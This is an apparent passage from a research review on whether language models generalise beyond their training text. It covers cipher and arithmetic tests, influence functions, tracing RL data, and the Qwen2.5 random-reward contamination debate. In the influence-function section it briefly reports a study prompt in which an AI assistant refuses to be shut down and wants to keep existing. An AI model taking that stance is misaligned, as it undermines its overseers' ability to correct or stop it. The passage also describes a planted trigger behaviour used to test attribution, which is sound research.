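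Writing out the steps makes a large difference. In *Strategy-Induct*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) tested many models on seven-letter words under all 25 shifts, using a plain prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, decoded 79.5% of the words, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B decoded 44.2%. The three popular shifts made up only 12% of the test, so most of the successes were on rare ones. Single words are easier than sentences, so it would be unfair to compare these scores directly with those from 2023. Still, these models plainly had a method that worked beyond the common shifts.

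Working step by step doesn't always make a model accurate. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on calculating formulas. When the model wrote out its working, its accuracy was 89.8% on ordinary formulas and 39.3% on versions with longer numbers, decimals or binary notation. Those versions are rarer in text but also harder, so the drop is much weaker evidence about coverage than the cipher results are.

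### How models add

We can also look inside a model to find out whether it has a general method. Anthropic researchers did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They broke the model's internal activity into "features", components that each respond to some recognisable pattern, and traced which features influenced which others.

For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One estimated the answer at around 92. The other handled only the last digits, where a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" led to "the sum ends in 5". Together these gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one, which was not the method it had used.

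Web text contains plenty of two-digit sums, so a correct answer to 36 + 59 is weak evidence of generalisation. Stronger evidence is that the same last-digit feature was active in texts that contained no written sum. One was a table of astronomical measurements in which each period lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the latest had started at minute 6. The model predicted that it would end at minute 45. Another was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to supply the year, 1995. When Anthropic's researchers swapped the feature for one that adds two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. So the model was using the feature to do arithmetic in text that looks nothing like a sum.

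This is good evidence of a reusable procedure, though part of that procedure is a memorised table. There are only 100 pairs of last digits, and all of them appear many times in any large body of text. The model can add numbers it has never seen together because its training text covers all the small pieces. Perhaps this is why Razeghi and colleagues found a much smaller gap for addition than for multiplication, which is harder to split up in this way, but they did not examine GPT-J's internal workings.

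Other researchers have found methods that rely less on tables. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a small network that learned clock arithmetic, in which 10 o'clock plus 4 hours is 2 o'clock, by treating each number as a point on each of several circles and adding the angles. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports a related method in full language models. A small model in *Assign and Add* (2026) used one addition component both for plain sums and for sums inside a longer task. Such reuse appears to matter for transfer, since *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) links success in a new format to the circuits the formats share.

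*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) comes closest to showing a general method that works less reliably on some inputs. In most of the open models it examined, though not in OLMo 2 32B, the internal representations of numbers followed regular wave patterns, the kind of structure needed to add numbers as angles. The models made more mistakes on numbers whose representations deviated from the pattern, and moving those representations back onto it made the arithmetic more accurate.

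If the stray numbers were mainly the rare ones, this would explain why the model is less accurate on rare numbers, even if it has the skill to do the arithmetic. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern for facts. The more often two related things, such as a country and its currency, appear together in OLMo's training text, the more simply the model tends to represent the relation between them (a correlation of 0.82).

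### Reasoning models

Developers use RL to train reasoning models to write out long working before they answer, so these models can be used to test whether RL removes the effects of pre-training. McCoy, Yao and colleagues reported the first result in 2024 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, after repeating some of their experiments on a preview of OpenAI's o1.

The gap between common and rare versions nearly disappeared. On acronyms, o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, where GPT-4 had scored 76% and 3%. Scores this high could hide a remaining difference, so the researchers made two tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list into alphabetical order much more accurately than into reverse order. With ciphers, it did equally well on shifts of 13 and 12 when the answer was a likely sentence, but better on 13 when the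 answer was less likely. It also wrote far more working for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, though it got almost all of both right.

Accuracy also remained lower when the correct answer was improbable. On ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% on the least probable sentences to 92% on the most probable.

Shift ciphers on single words were no longer a useful test by the time of o3-mini, a later OpenAI reasoning model. Chen and colleagues measured its accuracy at 98.4% across all 25 shifts at its highest effort setting.

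RL may have given these models a general skill where pre-training had left a patchy one. But OpenAI has not published the tasks it used to train o1, and shift ciphers are easy to generate and check automatically. If o1 was trained on them, RL just added examples of the rare shifts. The earlier models also had to answer without much working, so part of the improvement probably comes from writing out the steps, as GPT-4o's score suggests.

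The newest test shows how hard it is to tell from a single score whether a model lacks a skill or uses it unreliably. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reasoning models, with between 1.5 and 120 billion parameters, on arithmetic in base 10 and in base 7, which uses only the digits 0 to 6. Each model had 32 attempts at each problem. Every model solved every base-10 addition at least once, however long the numbers, but an average of 40% of the base-7 multiplication problems remained unsolved. Those figures are for different operations, so they can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the unfamiliar base.

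The smallest model, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, got three-digit addition in base 7 right on only 8% of first attempts, but it solved 98% of the problems within 32 attempts. Such a sum has several hundred possible answers, so 32 random guesses would include the right one only about one time in twenty. The model must therefore have had a workable method that it usually failed to carry out. It never solved a base-7 multiplication problem with numbers of seven or more digits.

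## Tracing a model's answers back to its training documents

The cipher and arithmetic experiments use a model's mistakes to infer what it learned from its training text. A more direct method would start from one answer and find the documents that led the model to give it. This is difficult, which is largely what Sutskever meant when he said that pre-training is hard to reason about.

Often nobody outside the developer can inspect a model's training documents. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of AI companies' openness, found that companies are most opaque about training data, computing power and how people use their models. Researchers therefore had to infer from the behaviour of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that its training text probably contained test questions.

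Even when a model's training data is public, it is hard to tell which documents shaped a given answer. The open model OLMo-2-32B-Instruct learned from 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025, *OLMoTrace*). Each document slightly adjusted the same 32 billion weights, so the contributions are mixed together in the finished model. The obvious way to measure one document's contribution is to retrain the model without it and compare the answers, but doing that for every document would take 3.2 billion training runs.

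### Influence functions

The statistician Frank Hampel introduced influence functions in 1974, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) extended them to language models with up to 52 billion weights. The method estimates, without retraining the model, how much an answer's probability would change if one document counted slightly more in training.

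Training looks for the weights, θ, that make the average loss over N documents as low as possible. Now give one document, d, a little extra weight, ε. Setting ε to 1/N is like adding a second copy of the document, and setting it to −1/N is like deleting it. The best values of the weights then shift, at a rate of:

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

The gradient, ∇L(d), has one number for each weight, which is how fast the loss on d rises as that weight increases. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The Hessian, H, is a table describing how steeply the average loss climbs as the weights move away from their trained values. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks the shift in directions that would make the model much worse at predicting the other documents.

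Let f be the log-probability of the answer, and ∇f the list showing how fast it rises with each weight. The influence of d on the answer is then:

Influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

Dividing this by N gives the estimated change in f from adding a second copy of d.

A hypothetical model has two weights and 1,000 training documents, and it gives the right answer to some question a probability of 20%. The answer's log-probability rises at a rate of 2 as the first weight increases and at a rate of 1 as the second increases, so ∇f = (2, 1). H contains the curvatures of the average loss, which are 8 along the first weight and 1 along the second. The table shows three documents.

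| Document | Gradient ∇L | Shift in the weights, −H⁻¹∇L | Influence | Probability of the answer with a second copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−2, 0) | (0.25, 0) | 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 | 20.01% |
| B | (0, −3) | (0, 3) | 1 × 3 = 3 | 20.06% |
| C | (4, 1) | (−0.5, −1) | −1 − 1 = −2 | 19.96% |

Document B helps the answer most, and document C makes it less likely. Comparing the gradients without H would put A first, with a score of 4 against 3 for B. Including H puts B ahead of A, because one extra document can hardly change the first weight.

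The calculation is also linear, so it predicts that adding extra copies of both A and B would raise the log-probability by the sum of their separate effects. In real training, effects may not add up this way. If two documents teach the same skill, deleting either one alone may change nothing, while deleting both removes the skill.

### What the method leaves out at scale

H has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 7 billion weights it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Grosse and colleagues replaced it with an approximation called EK-FAC. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and rebuilds its part of H from two much smaller tables, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the error signals that training sends back to it. They applied it only to the feed-forward layers, not to the attention layers, which move information between tokens.

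The formula also assumes that training reached a single best set of weights. In practice, developers stop earlier, and many sets of weights would do equally well. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret their scores more narrowly, as describing how the finished model would change if someone nudged it to fit d better while keeping its weights and outputs close to their original values. They expect the method to miss larger reorganisations during training, such as the formation of a new internal circuit.

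With these limits, Grosse and colleagues found that larger models drew on text related to the answer in a more abstract way. One test used a reply in which an AI assistant refused to be shut down and said it would like to continue existing. In a model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages, including one about bishops in the American colonies, had little in common with the reply beyond shared phrases. In the 52-billion-weight model, the most influential passage came from a science-fiction story in which the computer Hal pleads with the crew to stay.

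They also found that influence was spread over many passages, which makes it unlikely that typical answers come from memorising a few. But a passage had almost no influence if the words related to the answer came before those related to the question. This is a sharp limit on generalisation, since a person who reads that Brussels is Belgium's capital can name the capital when given the country, or the country when given the capital.

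### Documents that show a method

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the same technique in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* to compare recalling a fact with working something out. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Ranking all the pre-training text for a single question would take about as much computation as pre-training itself, so they sampled 5 million passages of 512 tokens, or 2.5 billion tokens in total, spread evenly through training.

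Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened, and 40 reasoning questions. The smaller model's reasoning questions were 20 two-step arithmetic problems, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and 20 that asked for the slope of the line through two points. The larger model answered the same slope questions and 20 linear equations, such as 5x + 21 = 91. The researchers chose problem types on which the models scored at least 80%. The models wrote out their working, and the influence scores covered the whole reply.

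For each question, the team then searched the 500 most influential passages, the top 0.01% of the sample, for the answer. With the 7-billion-weight model, they found it for 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the reasoning questions. With the larger model, they found it for 30% of the factual questions and none of the reasoning questions. A reasoning answer counted as found even if its steps were scattered across several passages.

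Passages showing how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematics, did appear among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. One was a JavaScript function that divides the difference in y by the difference in x, and another was a multiple-choice question asking for the formula.

The scores of all 5 million passages showed the same pattern. A passage that helped with one slope question tended to help with the others, whereas passages that helped with one factual question mostly did not help with other factual questions. To check whether similar wording caused this, the team wrote control questions that looked like the reasoning ones but stated the answer ("The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?"). The correlation mostly disappeared for these questions.

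The missing answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because few of the reasoning questions had a complete answer anywhere the team searched, so most of the answers had little chance of ranking highly. Answers to single reasoning steps were easier to find. For the smaller model, 9 of the 43 passages found with the answer to a reasoning step ranked in the top 0.02% (21%), compared with 35 of 73 for facts (48%). The difference is real, but much smaller than 55% against 7.4%. For the larger model, 4 of 7 passages with a reasoning step and 15 of 17 with a fact reached the top 0.02%.

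Even when a passage contained a needed step, that step may not have been why the passage was influential. A worksheet on the order of operations contained 5 − 3 = 2 and ranked second for a question that needed that step. But it also ranked in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions, most of which needed other calculations, so it seems to have been influential as a demonstration of arithmetic.

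Ruis and colleagues consider the opposite explanation, that the models relied on passages so rare that a sample of 2.5 billion tokens missed them. They think this unlikely because the influential passages in the sample were clearly relevant and because models would hardly need rare documents to subtract small numbers.

The study does not settle whether the models relied on coverage or generalisation, because that depends on what counts as covered. If a slope question is covered only when the training text contains the same two points, then nearly all of these questions were unfamiliar, and the models got at least 80% of such problems right, which would mean a high g in the earlier formula. If a question is covered when the text shows how to calculate a slope, they all belong in c, and the result supports Millidge's picture of pre-training as practice on a vast number of small tasks. The study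 also found little sign of a general skill that all the tasks share, since a passage's influence on one type of reasoning mostly did not predict its influence on another.

The evidence from Ruis and colleagues rules out the simplest version of the coverage view, that a model can only repeat answers it has read. They conclude that developers don't need to cover every case and could focus on text that demonstrates procedures. They do not dispute that models are often more accurate on common numbers than on rare ones.

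### Matching words

OLMoTrace performs a simpler check of whether the words of a reply appear in the training text. The Allen Institute for AI can offer this tool because it publishes all the training data for its OLMo models.

The system sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, so that looking up a phrase is like finding a word in a dictionary. For each position in the reply, it finds the longest run of tokens starting there that also appears in the corpus. It keeps the runs that are long or made of unusual words, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how many words they share with the whole conversation. This took 4.46 seconds for replies averaging 458 tokens.

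OLMo correctly solved a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics contest. OLMoTrace showed that one line of the working, which calculates that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, appears word for word in the post-training data. But a model that knew the formula would write the same line without having seen it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the output.

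Text matching can also make the opposite error and miss a document that the model learned from, because the document's wording differs from the answer's. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it fell well behind another method, because each new name broke the match and left fragments common to many programs.

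Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) measured how far matching and influence differ in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained an 8-billion-weight model on 160 billion tokens of web text and ranked the entire corpus with TrackStar, a faster influence method. They compared it with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks passages by the words they share with a query. To test a passage's influence, they trained the finished model on it for one more step and measured the change in the probability of the correct fact.

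BM25 was better at finding passages that stated the fact. The passages TrackStar found raised the probability of the answer more, although many never stated the fact. Some only made a certain kind of answer more likely, for example by repeating a common name or the usual wording of a relation. The two rankings agreed more closely in larger models and after more training.

Influential text can lack the answer even to a factual question, so the missing answers for reasoning questions in the Command R study are not enough to show that the models worked them out. The better evidence is that the same passages helped with many slope questions but hardly helped with the look-alike controls.

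### Checking the estimates by retraining

Influence scores are only useful if they predict the effect of retraining a model without certain examples. Ruis and colleagues tested this on fine-tuning data, where retraining is practical. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, then retrained it with 2,000 of them removed. Accuracy was 57% when they removed random examples, 43% when they removed those whose gradients best matched the test questions' gradients, and 38% when they removed those with the highest influence scores.

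Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had less success with influence functions. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, they report that the method did poorly in most of the settings they tried. They blame the approximations and fine-tuning that may not have converged. Their most basic objection is that changing a model's weights does not necessarily change what it does.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues published the first controlled test of influence functions on pre-training data in *Under the Influence* (November 2026). They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a single fact, and trained one model on the full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences containing that property. They took test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, and checked whether influence functions pointed to the removed sentences. The models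 used the GPT-2 design and were trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

The method worked on average, but its reliability varied widely. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten most influential sentences contained the same construction. The figure was at most 30% for reflexives ("The boy hurt himself") and at most 35% for facts. BM25 found the relevant sentences for reflexives every time.

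Many of the other influential sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model with "The boy hurt himself", though it contains no reflexive pronoun. For facts learned from Wikipedia, 19% of the top sentences mentioned both things the fact connects, such as Paris and France, and 66% mentioned only one.

Even when the team filtered out the sentences that supported a fact, the models often learned it anyway. By the team's counts, they still got more than half of the facts that the full models had learned. The filters probably missed some mentions, and a model can sometimes guess a fact from related ones. An answer may therefore depend on a lot of text that never states it, and a search for the source document would miss that text. The models were small, and the team trained each of them only once, though influence scores can change from one training run to the next.

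Adding up scores across a whole document also causes problems. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by Coalson and colleagues to make a small model less toxic. Removing the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxic output reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores had combined the influence of toxic passages with that of common function words and stray tokens in harmless text. When Coalson and colleagues penalised only the most influential clusters of tokens during pre-training, toxicity fell to between a tenth and a quarter of its former level.

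In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train a model to make a text it has written more likely, then less likely, and record which training samples' loss changes most. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces a single component of a model, such as an attention head, back to its training data, and tests the result by removing or adding that data during pre-training. Applying a method like this to a component such as the last-digit feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku might show which texts a model learned addition from.

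### Tracing the effects of RL

Researchers would need to trace the same answer to data from both stages of training to compare them. The large influence studies looked only at pre-training. Ruis and colleagues used replies from models that had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, but did not examine the fine-tuning data. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) says that a critical gap remains for RL in post-training.

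RL is harder to trace because the model produces much of its own training data. Pre-training documents exist before training starts, so removing one doesn't change the others. In RL, removing one attempt changes the weights, which changes the model's later attempts.

*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula that includes both effects and tests it on two simulated robots. The test compared the predicted effects of removing groups of training samples with the results of actual retraining. The rank correlations were 0.19 and 0.22, where 1 would be perfect, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for a simpler method that only compares gradients. Leaving out the effect on later attempts made almost no difference, so this complication, which is peculiar to RL, may be minor. But that test covered only two rounds of training and no language models.

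The evidence from a language model is discouraging. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behaviour in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct so that the right answer for a tracing method was known in advance. Ten SFT examples taught the model to associate the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". RL then gave a bonus to some of the early attempts that contained "QZXBT". In a closely matched earlier experiment, Nautiyal had retrained the model without the rewarded attempts, and the behaviour became 15 to 35 percentage points less frequent. Removing the same number of other attempts changed nothing. The rewarded attempts were therefore a cause, and a good tracing method should have found them.

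The standard methods found the right period of training at more than four times the chance rate. However, ranking the training steps by gradient size, without using any information about the behaviour, did as well or better in two of the three runs. The RL algorithm compares a group of attempts at the same prompt and learns nothing if they all earn the same reward. The bonus made rewards differ within more groups, so the steps with a bonus tended to have larger gradients. When Nautiyal tried to pick out individual attempts, the results varied between runs, and one of them changed when the same saved model generated a fresh set of attempts.

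The gradient for the "QZXBT" tokens alone did point in the expected direction in all three runs, but the other tokens obscured this signal when Nautiyal used the whole reply. A reasoning skill has no single identifying token, and a reasoning model may use it over thousands of tokens per attempt.

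## Qwen2.5: when random rewards appeared to teach mathematics

Much of the academic research on RL in 2025 started from Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models. The models were good at mathematics and anyone could download them, but Alibaba had not published their training text. Its contents misled many researchers, which became clear after an experiment in which RL seemed to work with meaningless rewards.

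### Gains without correct answers

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used RL to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics. They replaced the usual reward for a correct answer with other rewards, kept everything else the same, and measured accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. The model scored 49.4% before RL.

| Reward | Which attempts earned it | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
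|---|---|---|
| True | Those with the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those matching the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Wrong | Those matching a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | Half of all attempts, by coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Those that put an answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss therefore produced almost three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. Rewarding a random one in a thousand attempts also worked, though at a different speed. The gain from rewarding wrong answers is easier to explain. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, and that an attempt had to state a readable answer to earn a reward.

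The same training did little for other model families. Two versions of OLMo 2 improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers, and Meta's Llama models mostly stayed level or got worse when rewards were random or given for wrong answers.

The gains also shrank on newer questions. On the 2024 AIME, random rewards added 10.2 points and true rewards 15.3. On the 2025 AIME, which postdates the model's training data, every reward except the true one changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Each exam has only 30 questions, so differences of a point or two mean little.

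### A habit of writing code

Shao and colleagues first looked for an explanation in the model's answers. Before RL, 65% of its answers to MATH-500 contained Python code, although it couldn't run any. When asked for the distance between two points, it wrote a short program and then wrote the program's output itself, correct to many decimal places. It got 60.9% of answers right when it used code and 28.0% when it didn't. After training with random rewards, the model used code in up to 95.6% of its answers.

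To test whether the code caused the improvement, the team made the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, presumably because that model lacked the skill to solve problems this way.

But code can't be the whole explanation, because the model gained as much on MATH-500 as before when the team rewarded specific wrong answers only if they contained no Python. With true rewards, the model's use of code rose at first, then fell as its answers in ordinary language became more accurate. Shao and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was learning something from true rewards.

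### The training algorithm's bias

It is still odd that random rewards could strengthen any habit. The experiments used GRPO, a common RL algorithm that compares a group of attempts at each problem (16 here) and makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If the rewards are random, a good attempt is as likely to be discouraged as encouraged, so the changes should cancel out.

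Shao and colleagues' proposed explanation depends on a safeguard called clipping. The training program updated the model eight times on each batch of attempts. To prevent these updates from going too far, GRPO stops rewarding a token once its probability has risen by more than 20%, and stops penalising it once its probability has fallen by more than 20%. Past either limit, the token can still receive penalties or rewards that move its probability back towards its starting value.

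A token with a probability of 2% reaches its upper limit at 2.4%, and random updates can easily push it past that. For a token with a probability of 85%, the limit would be 102%, which no probability can reach. Clipping can therefore raise that token's probability but never lower it, so the model becomes more likely to write what it was already likely to write.

When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards gave no improvement on average, although some runs still jumped. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared GRPO with two algorithms that avoid this bias. With random rewards, the Qwen model's performance stayed flat under both, while under GRPO it rose in one run and fell in another. They also tested GRPO on a simple choice between two equally good options, and it drifted towards whichever was more likely at the start.

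Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) doubt that clipping explains the gains. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, they derived limits on the size of the clipping bias and concluded that it is too weak to teach a model anything. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another Alibaba model. They propose instead that random rewards do less harm to more accurate models, which produce fewer wrong attempts that could be rewarded by chance.

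### Finishing test questions from memory

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen2.5 had seen the test questions in training. They could not search its training data, so they gave the model the beginning of each question and checked whether it could complete the rest word for word. One MATH-500 question begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". From these words alone, Qwen2.5-7B produced the rest of the question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then correctly answered 7. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question about divisors.

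The table shows how often each model completed a question exactly after seeing the first 60% of it.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (American school contests) | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Given only the first 40% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5 completed 39.2% of the questions exactly. Its completion rate fell to zero on the last two tests, which appeared after its release. This makes it hard to argue that the model is simply good at guessing how mathematics questions end.

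The model also gave the right answer to 53.6% of MATH-500 problems after seeing only 60% of the question. It could have recalled the rest of the question and then solved it, so this doesn't prove that it had memorised the answers. Shao and colleagues found that it stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it couldn't have done by recalling memorised answers. But it stopped using code when they retold the problems as different stories. It seems to have learned a method that depended partly on familiar wording, which falls somewhere between recalling an answer and generalising.

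### A starting score that was too low

The choice of prompt also exaggerated the gains. Chat models expect a template, a set of markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends, but a base model has not learned to use them. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the template and 72.2% without it.

Shao and colleagues had measured a starting score of 49.4% using Qwen's official prompt template. Training on random rewards raised this by 21.4 points to 70.8%, slightly below the original model's score without the template. True rewards raised it to 78.5%, about six points above that template-free score. Most of the apparent gain in mathematics may therefore have come from the model getting used to the prompt's format.

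Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made a similar complaint about several RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, arguing that better prompts and settings could match much of the reported improvement without any training. In the comments on the LessWrong version of their critique, they pointed to three other evaluations in which the model's starting score was about 64%. A reader objected that better settings might raise the trained model's score too. They agreed that someone should ideally test both models the same way, but said that to their knowledge the trained models were not available.

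### Problems that nobody had seen

Wu and colleagues then repeated the RL experiments on arithmetic problems that a program generated at random, such as 45² − (94/6) / ((76/4) / (19/5) − 35³) + 81². They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of a given length and tested it on 300 others. The correct answers often had many decimal places, so the true reward gave partial credit for close answers.

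With true rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought small gains at most, which faded as the problems grew from five steps to ten. When the team rewarded wrong answers and penalised right ones, performance collapsed.

Wu and colleagues concluded that contamination was the main cause of the gains on MATH-500. They rejected the idea that Qwen2.5 was strong enough at mathematics to improve under any reward, since it was just as strong on the new problems. Their conclusion goes a little too far, because the generated problems were also a different kind of task. A habit that helps with contest questions, such as setting up a program, may not help with a long calculation, so random rewards could have failed on them even if the model had memorised nothing.

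Their own explanation combines contamination with clipping. On MATH-500, the untrained model already gave the digits of its answers high probabilities, and clipping favours high-probability tokens. On the ten-step problems, the probabilities were more spread out, so this bias had less effect.

### What later studies found

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (January 2026) supports the memorisation account. It compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B's internal activity on questions the model got right only after RL with misleading rewards with its activity on other questions. It reports signs of memorisation in Qwen2.5 and the later Qwen3-8B, but none in Llama or OLMo. Accuracy on LiveMathBench improved slightly, and the gains came on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random.

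But contamination can't explain every gain from random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used random rewards to train versions of OLMo 2 saved at different points in its original training, then tested them on newly generated school mathematics problems. Random rewards helped little with versions saved during most of pre-training. They produced large gains in some runs with versions saved after the start of mid-training, a late stage in which developers train on selected text, including text chosen for particular tasks.

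To check whether this was just because later versions write better attempts, Mao and colleagues trained two versions on identical attempts with identical random rewards. One came from the end of ordinary pre-training and the other from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. When the earlier version had written the attempts, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When the later version had written them, the earlier one gained 2.9 points and the later one 13.7. The later version's best run reached 80%, but picking the best of 16 runs requires knowing the correct answers, so the averages are a better guide.

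In another experiment, the researchers replaced the training questions with meaningless strings of tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. Neither version gave the model a problem to solve, so RL can only have strengthened a way of answering that the model already had.

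These results fit the view that pre-training creates abilities and RL draws them out. They are weaker evidence on whether pre-training generalises well. The test problems were new, but the text selected for mid-training may have contained many like them, so the ability could still have come from training on those.

The explanations are partly compatible. Clipping, or the chance drift of a noisy training run, could explain how a meaningless reward changes a model at all, while contamination and the model's existing habits could explain why the change raises its score. *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026), a review, describes how much each explanation contributes as an open question because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

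### What an RL gain can show

A rise in a Qwen2.5 model's score on MATH-500 could mean that RL taught it a new method, made it use an old one more often, helped it recall the test or accustomed it to the prompt. Nobody can tell these apart from the score alone, or measure how much of the test was in the training text without access to that text. Contamination can also make pre-training look better than it is, if some of the skill that random rewards seem to bring out is memory of the test questions.

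Some checks don't need the training text. Researchers can give the untrained model its best prompt, repeat the experiment on other model families, and test on questions written after the model's release. In the conference version of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues also recommend training a second copy of the model with random rewards. In their February 2026 revision, they conclude that the large gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

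*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a November study, compared a new way to score answers with this random-reward control. RL with the new reward raised a Qwen mathematics model's score on MATH-500 by 4.65 points, while random rewards raised it by 0.65 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Most of the gain therefore came from the new reward. But an informative reward can also strengthen remembered solutions, because they are usually correct. Showing that RL taught the model something new would also require testing it on problems that its training text could not have contained. The wider debate over whether RL can do this does not depend on Qwen2.5 alone.

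## Models trained with some text left out or replaced

Researchers could only infer from Qwen2.5's behaviour that it had probably read the test questions. They have more control if they train a model themselves on text that leaves out a subject, then test it on that subject. In the earlier formula, this sets c, the share of the test that training covered, to zero, so the score equals g, the accuracy on unfamiliar tasks. The model should fail if competence comes from coverage, but if it comes from generalisation, the model should recover part of the missing subject from everything else it has read.

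The test works only if the text is completely gone and a reader could in principle work out the answers from what is left. Someone who knew only old books might work out from a few examples how a short computer program behaves, but they could not work out who won an election thirty years after the last book came out.

### Text that stops at a date

Training only on text from before a chosen date leaves out many subjects at once. Owain Evans set out this idea in the talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, with 2019, 1900 and 200 AD as possible dates. In *Introducing talkie* (April 2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford described the largest such model they knew of.

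The language model talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. The cutoff is 1931 because works from 1930 and earlier are out of copyright in the United States. For comparison, a "modern twin" with the same architecture was trained with the same amount of computation on FineWeb, a collection of web pages.

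The twin did better on average, though the two were similar on basic language understanding and numeracy. When the team removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930, the gap roughly halved. The rest of the gap is hard to interpret because the twins' training texts differ a good deal in their mix of subjects as well as in date, as the team warns on the project's code page, talkie-lm.

The old text is also full of scanning errors. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of pre-1931 works learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. A simple clean-up of the machine transcriptions raised this to 70%. Both versions covered the same subjects, so a model's ability depends on how clean its text is as well as on what the text covers.

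Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, a smaller model with 7.24 billion parameters, on a corpus of 54 billion tokens dating from 1700 to 1913. Almost 98% of the corpus comes from books in Harvard's library. They tested the model on ARC-Easy, which consists of school science questions, and on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. They also selected the HellaSwag scenes on timeless topics, such as cooking and fishing, and had Claude rewrite some of them in the prose of the 1800s.

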